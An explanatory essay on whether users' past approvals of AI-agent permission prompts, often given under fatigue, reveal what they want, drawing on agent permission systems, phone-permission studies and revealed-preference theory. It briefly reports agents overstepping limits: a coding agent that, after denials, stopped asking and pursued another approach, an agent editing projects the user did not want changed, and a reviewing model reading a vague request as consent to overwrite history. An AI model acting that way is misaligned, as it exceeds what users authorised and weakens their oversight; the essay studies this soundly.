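# Whether past approvals given under fatigue show what users want their AI agents to do

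## What does it mean to learn an agent's permissions from past approvals?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or sharing data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of booking a flight. The user types a single request, and the agent works out that it needs a travel reservation tool, looks up the user's name and date of birth, supplies the credit card details and makes the booking.

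The user specified none of those steps, and any of them may go wrong. The reservation tool may require a passport number that isn't needed for a domestic flight, or the user may not want to share it at all. Developers therefore often make agents stop before certain actions and ask the user to approve or deny each one. This request is called a permission prompt.

An approval record contains what an agent asked its user, when it asked, and how the user answered. People tire of prompts, and a program that could predict its user's answers could stop asking. Learning permissions from past approvals means turning this record into a permission policy, which is a set of rules or a trained predictor that decides which actions go ahead, which are blocked, and which the agent must refer to the user.

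The idea is older than AI agents. Security researchers call it policy mining, which *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) defines as inferring access rules from existing authorisation data such as access logs. Xu and Stoller did this in 2014. By 2018, Cotrini and colleagues were working on sparse logs, where overly permissive rules are a central concern, according to *VEPA* (2026), a proposal for agent safeguards that change with experience. Approval records pose a further difficulty because people gave their answers in the middle of other work.

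### What a prompt shows and what the answers do

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the prompt that appears when the agent tries to run a project's tests. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can choose one of four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to a mode in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user; or no.

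An approval prompt that shows a command often gives the user little idea of what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises all the code in the script.

Permission prompts tend to offer the same few answers, though the wording varies by product. "Allow once" permits one action and requires a new prompt for the next. "Always allow" creates a lasting permission. Some designs add an option between these two. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for the add-on skills that agents use, offers "Allow this session", which stops repeat prompts for the same capability under the same limits without expanding what the skill may access.

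When a user denies a request, they refuse one action. The agent may then look for another way to reach the same goal, which the user may or may not want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say whether they are denying a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

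Permission prompts do not always include "Never allow", which is a standing refusal. In Anthropic's example, the only way to refuse is "No", which applies only to the action at hand. Users can build up lasting permissions by clicking on such prompts, but to create a lasting prohibition they have to write a rule in the settings.

### From record to policy

A user's answer to a permission request can govern an agent's later actions in three ways. The user can choose an option that creates a standing rule, a model can use the answer to predict what the user would say next time, or a program can determine that the answer covers the new case.

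When a user picks "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves that approval as a rule in a settings file and applies it in every future session in that code repository. Approvals to edit files lapse when the session ends. How much a rule allows depends on its wording. An asterisk stands for any text, so a rule for `git log *` lets the agent look through a project's history, while `git *` lets it do anything that the version-control program git can do, including sending code to other people. Claude Code offers the "don't ask again" answer only when the prompt can display everything the answer would allow. If rules conflict, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, and an ask rule overrides an allow rule.

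The automation company Zapier has built the same idea into its software kit for developers as an experimental feature. According to Zapier's *Permissions*, a new credential starts with an empty policy, and each request that no rule covers prompts the user to pick a scope, typically "Read only" or "Read + Write", and approve or deny it. Here a denial does create a lasting rule. Approval to read does not cover writing, so a program that first reads and later tries to write triggers a second prompt.

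Codex also saves a rule when the user adds a command to its allow list. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the agent may propose how broad the rule should be, and users should review the suggestion carefully. The software company GitLab planned to carry approvals over from one session to the next, but the work is paused. GitLab's reason, given in *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, is that asking again has no security benefit once the user has made "a deliberate trust decision", but a saved click doesn't show whether the decision was deliberate.

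Rules can also come from many past sessions at once. Claude Code has a built-in command that scans up to 50 recent sessions and turns frequent requests into allow rules. In *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, Masaoka (2026) ran it on a history of 565 shell commands and 52 calls to outside tools. It added four rules, all for looking up documentation. The command counts how often an action occurs, but it keeps only read-only actions and discards anything that changes files or could run arbitrary code, however frequent. The resulting rules therefore depend very little on frequency and mostly on a prior judgment about which actions are harmless.

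Prediction relies more heavily on the record of past decisions. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people about data-sharing scenarios and used the answers to build a "permission assistant." The assistant gives a language model a few of a user's past decisions as examples and fills the gaps using other users who answered similarly. Its predictions matched people's own answers about 85% of the time.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) applied prediction to a coding agent. Their program scores each proposed action with logistic regression, a formula that weighs 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how many earlier approvals and denials the developer has given. Actions with high scores go ahead silently, those with middling scores go ahead and are noted in a summary, and those with low scores bring up a prompt. The program adjusts its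 weights after every answer. Five approvals on a minor file lower the threshold for acting on that file in later sessions, and three denials on a file that other software depends on raise it. When Shukla and colleagues tested the system with simulated developers, an approval rate of 90% or more also switched on a general preference for fewer check-ins. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, so its designers did not treat approvals and denials as the only evidence. Users can set hard limits, which the program checks before it uses the score.

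The logical route avoids guessing at the user's next answer. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a program named ConLeash that reduces every action to a boundary with four parts: where the data come from (*l*ᵢ), where they go (*l*ₒ), whether they are sensitive (τ), and what the action does to them, such as reading, writing or deleting (*E*). Let φ be the boundary of a new action and φ′ one that the user has already approved. The approval covers the new action when each part of φ falls within the matching part of φ′:

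φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if *l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′, *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and *E* ⊑ *E*′

If no rule covers the action, or if the most specific rules that do cover it disagree, the user gets a prompt.

In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent answering a product enquiry needs to find a price, and the user allows it to search the folder `/project/sales/`. Later searches in that folder run without a prompt, but a search of `/home/`, which holds private files, triggers a new prompt. An ordinary "Always Allow" applies to the whole search tool, so a user who clicked it to look up a price would also have allowed searches of the private files.

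Strict logic determines whether a request falls within a permission's boundary, but someone still has to decide how wide the first boundary should be. Permission to read two files in a folder might be widened to cover the whole folder, and the two approvals don't establish whether it should be. ConLeash offers the user several widths and lets them choose.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. Two of them update the policy from the user's answers during a task without asking, and the user can't prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat a one-time decision as holding for all future circumstances.

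### A developer and 400 prompts

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses a coding agent that asks before every action, including reading a file. (Claude Code runs most read-only commands without a prompt.) Over two weeks she answers 400 prompts and approves 388 of them, or 97%. She always chooses the one-time answer, so the agent keeps asking.

| Action | Prompts | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
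|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads and test runs | 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Package installs | 80 | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Pushes to a shared branch | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| All | 400 | 388 | 12 | 97% |

A package is ready-made code from elsewhere that a project builds on. Pushing to a shared branch means uploading changes to a version of the code that colleagues also use, so a mistake there affects them too. Both pushes she refused were among the first ten prompts of the day.

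May the agent now push without asking?

A system that relies on standing rules has to keep asking her, since she never created one. Shukla and colleagues' test would count her as a developer who prefers fewer check-ins, because her overall approval rate is well above the 90% threshold, mostly thanks to file reads and test runs. Her rate for pushes alone is exactly 90%. These rates alone would not let the agent push without asking, because Hedwig's score also depends on how much damage an action could do. ConLeash would ignore the 300 reads and test runs when deciding whether to allow a push, because permission to read does not include permission to write, and approval to run tests on her own machine does not cover sending code elsewhere.

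Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model does the reviewing, would use a different distinction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes default settings that block pushes directly to a project's main branch but allow pushes to the branch the agent is working on and installs of packages the project already lists. Under these defaults, the decision depends on which branch she shares with her colleagues, not on her approval rate.

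### What one click can show

These designs disagree partly because they take an approval to be evidence of different things. At least four are possible.

A choice is only the event of her pressing "yes" on a particular prompt at a particular time, when she could have pressed "no". The record shows 18 such choices in favour of a push, all of which she could have made without reading the prompts.

A preference ranks one outcome above another, and revealed preference is the view that people's choices show what they prefer. To apply this view to prompts, we have to specify which outcomes she was comparing. Saying yes let her get on with her work, while saying no meant stopping to find out what was wrong, so she was hardly weighing a push against no push in the abstract. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner complained of having "to click something" every ten seconds, and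 the researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Someone in that position may have a real preference for making the prompt go away.

A developer's considered judgment about a push is what she would decide with attention, time and an understanding of the consequences. She may never have made that judgment, in which case the record of her approvals cannot contain it. A developer who approves `python3 setup.py` without opening the script has made a choice, and perhaps expressed a preference, but she has not judged the code.

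An authorisation makes a particular act allowed. Her "yes" to Tuesday's push authorised it whatever she was thinking, unless her inattention voids the authorisation, which is a question for ethics. Authorising an act is different from wanting it, and either can happen without the other. Yan (2026) writes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that "user preference is not task authorization". She might be glad to see a push that she never approved. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to an entire workspace in order to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. The agent had permission to make those other changes, but the interviewee had not wanted them.

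An authorisation also has a scope, which is hard to judge even for a system built to do so. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode's reviewing model had let through. In most of them, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said or approved earlier covered the action. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern" in discussing other cases, where the user had previously approved something similar.

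Each of the 18 approvals authorised a single push, even if together they may look more like a pattern. To get from them to the next push, the agent needs a claim about what the developer prefers or would judge best. Her habit of answering one prompt at a time does not clearly support that claim, because she may like being asked. When Yan let people set standing rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask". The two refusals are also hard to interpret, because the counts in the table fit at least two explanations. She may read the prompts in the morning and stop reading them by eleven, in which case many of the 18 approvals are weak evidence of what she thinks about pushes. Or she may have read all twenty prompts with care, and the two pushes she refused were bad ones that happened to come early.

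## How well do past decisions predict a user's next one?

Researchers first studied how to predict permission decisions on smartphones, where apps request protected data far too often for anyone to approve each request. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent modified Android phones to 36 people for a week and logged 27 million requests. Even the requests that most seemed to warrant a prompt, such as those for location or text messages, occurred roughly every 20 seconds. When participants returned the phones, they looked at screenshots taken during the week and said whether they would have blocked what an app was doing at that moment.

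Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests that apps made while they were using the phone. They objected to 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of requests from apps in the background. Participants also differed a great deal from one another, and two standard privacy-attitude questionnaires did not explain the differences. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that a phone would have to learn what each user finds appropriate from that user's own decisions. Their first statistical models did this moderately well. Given one request a participant would have blocked and one a participant would have allowed, the models ranked the pair correctly about 70% of the time when the screen was on and 80% when it was off, compared with 50% for guessing.

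### Asking on first use

Phones already used a crude prediction method called ask-on-first-use. The phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a type of data, then applies the answer to every later request of that type from the same app. The prediction is that the user would give the same answer each time. For example, if someone lets a map app read her location while she is driving, the app can also read it overnight.

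Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how often a user's first decision fails to predict later ones. For about a month, 131 people carried phones that displayed a daily prompt about one recent permission request, and they answered whether they would have allowed it. The prompts made clear that the answer would not affect the app. Participants gave 4,224 answers and wanted to refuse 60% of the requests. For the median participant, the first answer was wrong for 15.4% of later requests.

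The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible, and how often the user had refused similar requests. Its median error was 7.8%, but it needed about 24 prompts per user, twice as many as asking on first use required. A revised version started from other people's answers and then learned from the user's first answer to each new kind of request. After 12 prompts, its error was 3.2%. Using only other people's answers gave an error of about 33%. In a follow-up, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, the same group built a classifier into Android.

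Some people were much easier to predict than others. Just over half of participants (53%) gave nearly the same answer every time, refusing either at most 10% of requests or at least 90%. Wijesekera and colleagues call these people "Defaulters" and the rest "Contextuals", because the rest considered whether the app was visible. Asking on first use matched 93% of a typical Defaulter's answers but only 64% of a typical Contextual's. After six prompts, the revised classifier was almost always right about Defaulters.

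A Defaulter may hold a firm view about privacy, or may answer without looking. The classifier predicts both equally well, so it can score highly even on a record full of automatic answers. In this study, many of the automatic answers were refusals, which had no downside for the participants. The researchers expected many habitual refusers to become more selective if refusing could break their apps. A coding agent creates the opposite incentive, because refusing a request holds up the user's work and approving it is easier.

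Ten participants, all Contextuals, remained hard to predict after 12 prompts. The classifier had low confidence in some of its predictions for these people and matched only about 60% of their answers. Wijesekera and colleagues could not tell whether these participants were answering at random or weighing something the phone did not record.

Inconsistent answers raise a similar problem. Another group's earlier project had discarded cases in which a user refused a permission and later allowed it. Wijesekera and colleagues object that such reversals happen nearly half the time and reflect real differences between situations. That is plausible for people who answer one prompt a day, but when someone answers dozens, a reversal might also mean that she had stopped reading. Wijesekera and colleagues found that asking several times about the same kind of request improved their predictions, but they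 warned that it could habituate users and make the answers less reliable.

### Predicting what people will share with an agent

AI agents make prediction harder because they may request types of data that nobody listed in advance. A classifier trained on a fixed list would need retraining for each new type. Wu and colleagues avoided this in their permission assistant by using a language model for the predictions, since it can interpret requests for new types of data.

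The 205 participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions from areas such as travel, finance and entertainment. Each question described a task, the tools the agent would use, and the pieces of data it would share if permitted. For each piece, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it.

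The assistant combines two methods. In the first, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) receives a description of the user, including age range, education and attitude to privacy, along with written descriptions of the user's past decisions. For example, one could say that the user asked for last year's tax details, a tax tool requested their Social Security number, and the user refused. The model then predicts the user's answer to a new request and produces a confidence level for that prediction. Used alone, this method matched 84.4% of answers.

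The other method is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes. The program represents each user and each request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages these lists along the links between users and the requests they answered, so that people who answer alike end up with similar lists. To predict an answer, it multiplies the user's list by the request's list entry by entry and adds the results. A high total means the user would probably agree. Its predictions matched 83.3% of answers, but it cannot predict answers about a type of data that no user has been asked about.

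Wu and colleagues combined the two methods by taking the collaborative predictions that were most likely to be right and giving them to the language model as additional examples. The hybrid matched 85.1% of answers, only slightly more than the language model alone. The model tended to follow the collaborative predictions even when they were wrong.

These figures need a baseline. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were grants, so a program that granted every request would have scored

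5,244 / 7,563 = 69.3%

Always granting has a higher overall accuracy than the hybrid had without any of the user's past decisions, which was 66.9%. But always granting gets every refusal wrong, while the hybrid without history still caught about 69% of them.

| Predictor | Answers matched | Refusals wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|
| Always grant | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hybrid, no history | 66.9% | 30.6% |
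| Hybrid, 1–4 past queries | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Hybrid, 4–16 past queries | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A query here is a whole task, such as booking a trip, and may involve decisions about several pieces of data. Knowing how a user responded to just one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Even with the full history, the hybrid would have shared data in about 350 of the 2,319 cases where the user had said never to share it.

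An agent could act without asking only when a prediction has very high confidence. At a strict threshold, 94.4% of the hybrid's predictions were right, but they covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer almost three-quarters of prompts. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under the same restriction: its predictions were right 95.8% of the time and covered 27.3% of requests.

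The test also left out both kinds of one-time answer, in which participants asked to be consulted again. These made up more than half of all answers on average, since participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%. A working assistant would have to recognise these cases and ask the user, and the 85.1% figure does not measure whether it could. The test would have excluded every answer from the developer with 400 prompts, who gave only one-time answers.

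As with the phones, people who varied their answers were harder to predict. The assistant predicted every answer correctly for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of answers for one participant. That person shared freely in areas such as travel and health but tended to refuse in finance and shopping, so examples from one group of topics led to wrong predictions about the other. Accuracy also depended on the type of data, and was 100% for fitness goals and hobbies but only 59.1% for payment details. Most of the mistakes about payment details were refusals of requests the user would have granted, which protects the data but may stop the agent from finishing the task.

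Wu and colleagues also examined whether people's answers were sensible. When they designed the scenarios, they listed the data that each tool needed, and in a quarter of the permission questions the agent also asked for something unnecessary. This let them measure over-permissioning, or granting more access than the task needs. No participant gave the appropriate answer every time, and only 3% never over-permissioned. Nine in ten did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw.

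Some of this oversharing came from misunderstanding. Before answering the permission questions, participants identified the data they thought a task required. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they had wrongly identified it as necessary, but also more than a third of the time when they knew it was unnecessary. Some may have thought the data harmless, and people are entitled to share more than a task requires. Still, a program trained to reproduce such answers will also reproduce the oversharing, and will be scored as more accurate for doing so.

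### Inferring one approval from another

A language model's prediction is hard to check because the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIEL, a system that traces each decision to particular past answers. ARIEL shares data only if the user's earlier judgments imply that sharing is acceptable.

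ARIEL describes every request in five parts: the type of data, the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or condition of sharing. A language model then builds a ladder for each part except the person, who is always the user. Higher rungs hold more sensitive data on the data ladder, and people and organisations the user trusts less on the recipient ladder. On the sender and purpose ladders, higher rungs mean less authority or weaker safeguards. The model infers the order from the user's past judgments when it can, and otherwise from general social norms. For example, if a user allowed something for parents but refused it for friends, parents go on a lower rung.

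When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one part. Let *p* be the rung of the differing part in the new request and *p*′ its rung in the old one. Two rules apply:

- If the user approved the old request and *p* ≤ *p*′, the old answer counts as a vote to approve the new one.
- If the user refused the old request and *p*′ ≤ *p*, the old answer counts as a vote to refuse the new one.

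The majority decides. If the votes are tied, or if no past request qualifies, ARIEL refers the request to the user.

Suppose a user let a bank have her full Social Security number to open a checking account, and the bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. The two requests differ only in the type of data, and the partial number is less sensitive, so the earlier approval covers it. If she had approved only the partial number, that approval would not cover a request for the full one, and ARIEL would ask her. Refusals work in the other direction, so a user who would not give a hospital part of the number has implicitly refused to give the hospital the full number.

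The inference is reasonable if she considered the first request. But if she approved sharing her full Social Security number without reading the prompt, and the record contains no other relevant decisions, ARIEL will treat her as willing to give the bank, for the same purpose, anything it ranks as no more sensitive. Careless approvals do the most damage when they concern the most sensitive data, because more types of data rank below it. The ranking of recipients creates the same problem. A careless approval for an advertising agency would extend to every recipient that the system ranks as more trustworthy.

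Careless approvals can also outweigh a deliberate refusal. The same user might have read a prompt carefully and refused to give the bank her phone number. If the bank later asks for her contact list, which is more sensitive, that refusal counts as a vote against sharing it. Her careless approval of the request for her Social Security number counts as a vote for sharing, and ARIEL refers the tie to her. If she has also clicked through a request for her medical records, the vote is two to one and ARIEL shares the contacts. Flemings and colleagues note that ARIEL could refer all such conflicts to the user instead of counting votes. That would protect her refusal here, but a careless approval would still be enough for ARIEL to share data when she had not refused anything relevant.

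To test ARIEL, they used two existing surveys in which people had judged whether certain transfers of data were acceptable. One concerned voice assistants in the home and the other concerned student records. For each of 802 people, they treated 60 answers as the past and tried to predict 10 others. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted approvals that were correct) with recall (the share of real approvals that the system found):

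F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 for refusals in the same way. The table gives results with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. "Plain prompting" means giving the model the 60 past answers and asking it for a judgment.

| Survey and method | F1, approvals | F1, refusals | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, plain prompting | 79.0% | 90.6% | 5,000 of 5,000 |
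| Smart home, ARIEL | 87.4% | 94.2% | 3,810 of 5,000 |
| Smart home, plain prompting on the requests ARIEL answered | 85.7% | 94.0% | 3,810 of 5,000 |
| Education, plain prompting | 74.0% | 82.9% | 3,020 of 3,020 |
| Education, ARIEL | 84.8% | 89.2% | 1,603 of 3,020 |
| Education, plain prompting on the requests ARIEL answered | 82.0% | 88.6% | 1,603 of 3,020 |

Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL cut the F1 error for approvals by up to 40.6%. That figure comes from the education survey, where ARIEL answered only 53% of requests and plain prompting, the method they compared it with, answered nearly all of them. On the requests that both answered, plain prompting came within three percentage points of ARIEL for approvals and within one for refusals. Most of the improvement with GPT-5 therefore came from leaving the harder requests to the user.

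That is still useful, since an agent needs a way to decide when to ask the user. Language models were bad at this. When allowed to answer "undetermined", GPT-5 did so for only 79 of the 5,000 smart-home requests, while ARIEL referred 1,190 to the user. ARIEL also raised the F1 for approvals of a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, from 62.5% to 75.5% on the smart-home survey.

Models predicted users' answers better from their past answers than from general privacy norms. On the smart-home survey, a program that approved everything would have an F1 of 52% for approvals. With neither norms nor past answers in the prompt, the study's three large models scored between 27% and 49%. They scored 58% or 59% when the prompt listed general norms drawn from the survey's results, and between 79% and 82% with the user's own past answers. Past answers therefore help predict what the same person will say next,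 at least on a questionnaire.

Even there, people sometimes contradicted themselves. One participant refused to let a voice assistant share bank details with a finance service to make transactions, then allowed it when no purpose was stated. The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Five involved such contradictions, and the rest came from badly built ladders or from placing an item on the wrong rung. They say the fundamental difficulty is telling whether a wrong prediction comes from ARIEL's reasoning or from the user's inconsistency. They propose that the agent consult the user when it detects a contradiction, which would add to the prompts ARIEL was meant to reduce.

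### Learning how often to check in

Wu et al. and Flemings et al. tried to predict the user's answer. Hedwig, the coding agent built by Shukla et al., instead uses past answers to decide whether to ask at all. Approvals and denials adjust the weights in its scoring formula. Hedwig stores corrections and instructions as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the language model's prompt when a similar task comes up.

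In a demonstration, a developer chose between two designs for a function and asked for fewer interruptions over low-risk internal changes. In the next session, Hedwig retrieved that guidance, and the agent did not raise the design question again. The agent also read two files without asking, because the developer had approved reading them before. A developer who regrets trusting the agent more can withdraw that trust for one topic without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned.

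Hedwig starts with weights based on its designers' assumptions about risk. To see how it adapts, Shukla and colleagues invented several developers. A cautious one refused all changes to the parts of a program that other software relies on, while a permissive one approved 19 of 20 actions. After training on each developer's history, Hedwig carried out two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. A language model judged which changes each developer would want to review.

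For the cautious developer, the judge picked four changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge picked none, but Hedwig still asked four times, partly because its designers require a check on certain structural changes however much the developer trusts it. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition once and describe the results as illustrative. They have not yet run a study with users, so they can't say how often Hedwig's decisions to proceed match what a real developer would have wanted.

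The invented histories do show what Hedwig would learn from a long run of approvals. In a separate exercise, training on the permissive developer's decisions greatly increased the weight Hedwig gives to the coding model's confidence in its own work, by about three times as much as training on the cautious developer's decisions did. Someone who approved changes without reading them would leave almost the same approvals and denials as someone who is permissive by choice. Hedwig's record of how carefully each developer reviews changes might distinguish the two, but the researchers have not tested this.

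### Agreement with the record

The accuracy figures for phones, for Wu and colleagues' assistant and for ARIEL all measure agreement with answers that people gave to researchers. Those people answered under better conditions than busy agent users do. The 2017 phone study asked about one request a day. Wu and colleagues began with questions about the importance of privacy to make participants more cautious, and with every permission question they warned that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

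ARIEL's data came from questionnaires that did not concern AI agents. Participants in the smart-home survey judged about 180 scenarios each, so some may have tired, but the test did not track their answers over time. Flemings and colleagues know of no public dataset of people's privacy preferences over time. None of these results therefore shows how well a predictor performs on a record of decisions someone made while growing tired of prompts. Newer language models may well score higher on the same tests, but the scores would still measure agreement with the same kind of answers.

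A predictor might even do better on approvals given under fatigue, because a user who approves everything after eleven in the morning is very easy to predict from then on. Salerno and colleagues, who followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. An accuracy score computed from the record cannot show whether a designer has made that mistake, because it counts a prediction as correct even when it matches an approval the user gave without paying attention.

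The developer with 400 prompts shows how far this can go. Suppose that a program could predict her considered judgment perfectly, and compare it with one that always approves. Let *r* be the number of refusals in her record, and assume that she meant all of them. Let *m* be the number of approvals that she would have refused if she had read the prompt. Measured against the record, the program that always approves makes *r* errors. The perfect program makes *m* errors, because it predicts a refusal wherever she approved by mistake. The program that always approves therefore gets the higher score whenever

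*m* > *r*

Her record contains 12 refusals. If she approved 13 actions by mistake, or 3.4% of her 388 approvals, a predictor that approved everything would match the record better than one that always predicted what she actually wanted. Detecting this error would require her considered judgment on some of the same requests, or a separate estimate of how often she approves without reading.

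## Why might an approval show what a user wants?

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. They observe what shoppers buy at various prices, fit a formula to the purchases, and use it to predict what the same shoppers would buy at new prices. Learning permissions from approvals similarly means using the actions a user has approved to predict which new ones she would allow.

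### Samuelson and the weak axiom

In the early twentieth century, economists explained purchases by utility. A shopper bought bread, they said, because it gave her more satisfaction than anything else she could get for the money. But the only sign of that satisfaction was the purchase itself, so the explanation was circular. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson complained that even theorists who had given up utility as a psychological concept kept "vestigial traces" of it. He proposed starting from choices alone and asking what pattern they must follow if the person making them is consistent. Economists now call this approach revealed preference and the pattern the weak axiom of revealed preference.

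Suppose a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first. Under the axiom, she must not buy the second on another occasion when she could still afford the first. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give a version that applies to any menu of options. Let *B* be a menu, *A* a smaller menu made by removing some of its options, and *c*(*B*) the single option that a person picks from *B*. Then:

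if *c*(*B*) is still available in *A*, then *c*(*A*) = *c*(*B*)

In other words, removing options she did not pick should not change her choice. Two users might answer a permission prompt as follows.

| Answers on offer | First user picks | Second user picks |
|---|---|---|
| Once, this session, always | This session | This session |
| Once, this session | This session | Once |

Only the first user's choices satisfy the axiom. The second user chose "this session" over "once", then chose "once" over "this session", so no single ranking of the answers fits both choices.

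Economists have a related test for a whole set of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys work based on a theorem Afriat proved in 1967. A shopper's purchases could have come from maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if they contain no cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in which at least one preference is strict.

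### What the axiom can test in an approval record

Most approval records contain no choices like those in the table, because each prompt offers only "allow" or "deny". To break the weak axiom, a person needs two menus that share at least two options. The menus that the developer with 400 prompts faced look like this:

{push 1, nothing}, {push 2, nothing}, {push 3, nothing}, …

Any two of these menus share only one option, "nothing", so the axiom holds however she answers. All 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to answer 400 prompts pass, including approving everything, refusing everything and tossing a coin each time. Every set of answers would also pass a test for cycles, because each approval ranks an action above doing nothing, each refusal ranks one below it, and she never compares two actions directly.

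The result changes if all her pushes count as the same option. She then approved that option 18 times and refused it twice, which is inconsistent if a person must always pick the same thing from the same menu. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a looser version, in which a person may pick different options from one menu because of circumstances that the model leaves out. These could include the time of day or the quality of the code. Whether she was inconsistent depends on which pushes we treat as the same, and we can't determine that from her clicks.

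In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Sen's example is a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Choosing nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second breaks the axiom, but her behaviour isn't confused.

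Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the permission prompt can display everything that answer would allow. A user who sees the option therefore learns that the prompt can show her everything she would be allowing, and she might reasonably give a broader permission than she would have without that information.

A designer could still apply the axiom to prompts with three or more answers by varying which ones appear. But a user who always clicks the top button would satisfy it, as long as the buttons stay in the same order. Rubinstein and Salant describe a similar case, in which a decision maker receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order, ignores their contents and picks the one on top. An observer would be wrong to conclude that the decision maker thought the chosen candidate was better. Rubinstein and Salant recommend recording the order of the options and other such details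 along with the menu and the choice, since these are often just as easy to observe.

### The case for approvals

Any approval record passes a consistency test, whatever it contains, so consistency can't support the claim that approvals show what users want. That claim has to rest on the conditions in which people give their answers.

A designer who wants to learn from approvals needs to claim only that they are good evidence of what users want, and better than the alternatives. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates two stronger claims, that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices and that choices are the only evidence economists should use. Many economists have held less strict views than either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely did not follow Samuelson in defining preferences by choices, and Moscati (2019),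 in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson himself was already working with ordinary preference rankings from around mid-1938.

An approval may show what a user wants because the user gives it in context. When the developer answers a prompt about a push, she knows what she has just changed, who else is using the branch and whether a release is due that afternoon. A questionnaire written in advance could not cover all of this. The phone study by Wijesekera and colleagues supports this point, since people's first answers often failed to predict their later ones.

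Users also have a stake in their answers. If the developer approves a bad push, she may lose an afternoon repairing it, and if she refuses a good one, her task stays unfinished. The phone participants had no such stake, because their answers changed nothing.

Collecting approvals doesn't require asking the user extra questions. If she had to give the 60 answers that ARIEL relied on before she could start work, she might well give up. A record of her approvals builds up while she does something she wanted to do anyway.

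The last premise is that the developer has the authority to decide what happens on her own computer, within her employer's rules. A designer who disregards her approvals because she can't have meant them is replacing her judgment with the designer's own. This is a serious objection to second-guessing users, but each approval authorised only one push, so a designer who cared only about her authority might prefer to ask every time.

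Together, these premises make a good case that an approval shows what a user wants if the user has thought about it. The case depends mostly on the first premise. The developer may know that a release is due that afternoon, but this affects her answer only if she notices that the prompt is about a push.

### What people say about privacy and what they do

Privacy researchers have reason to distrust the obvious alternative to learning from approvals, which is asking people in advance what they want. People who say they guard their data often hand it over, a discrepancy known as the privacy paradox. For *The Privacy Paradox*, Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) asked students how willing they would be to disclose particular pieces of personal information. Weeks later, someone presented as a market researcher asked them for the same information, and they disclosed considerably more than they had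 said they would.

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) rejects the revealed-preference conclusion that the students cared less about privacy than they claimed. Giving one company a phone number is a decision about risk in a specific setting, so someone can value privacy highly in general and still think that this disclosure is unlikely to do harm. People may also give up on protecting their data because they cannot manage requests from so many organisations.

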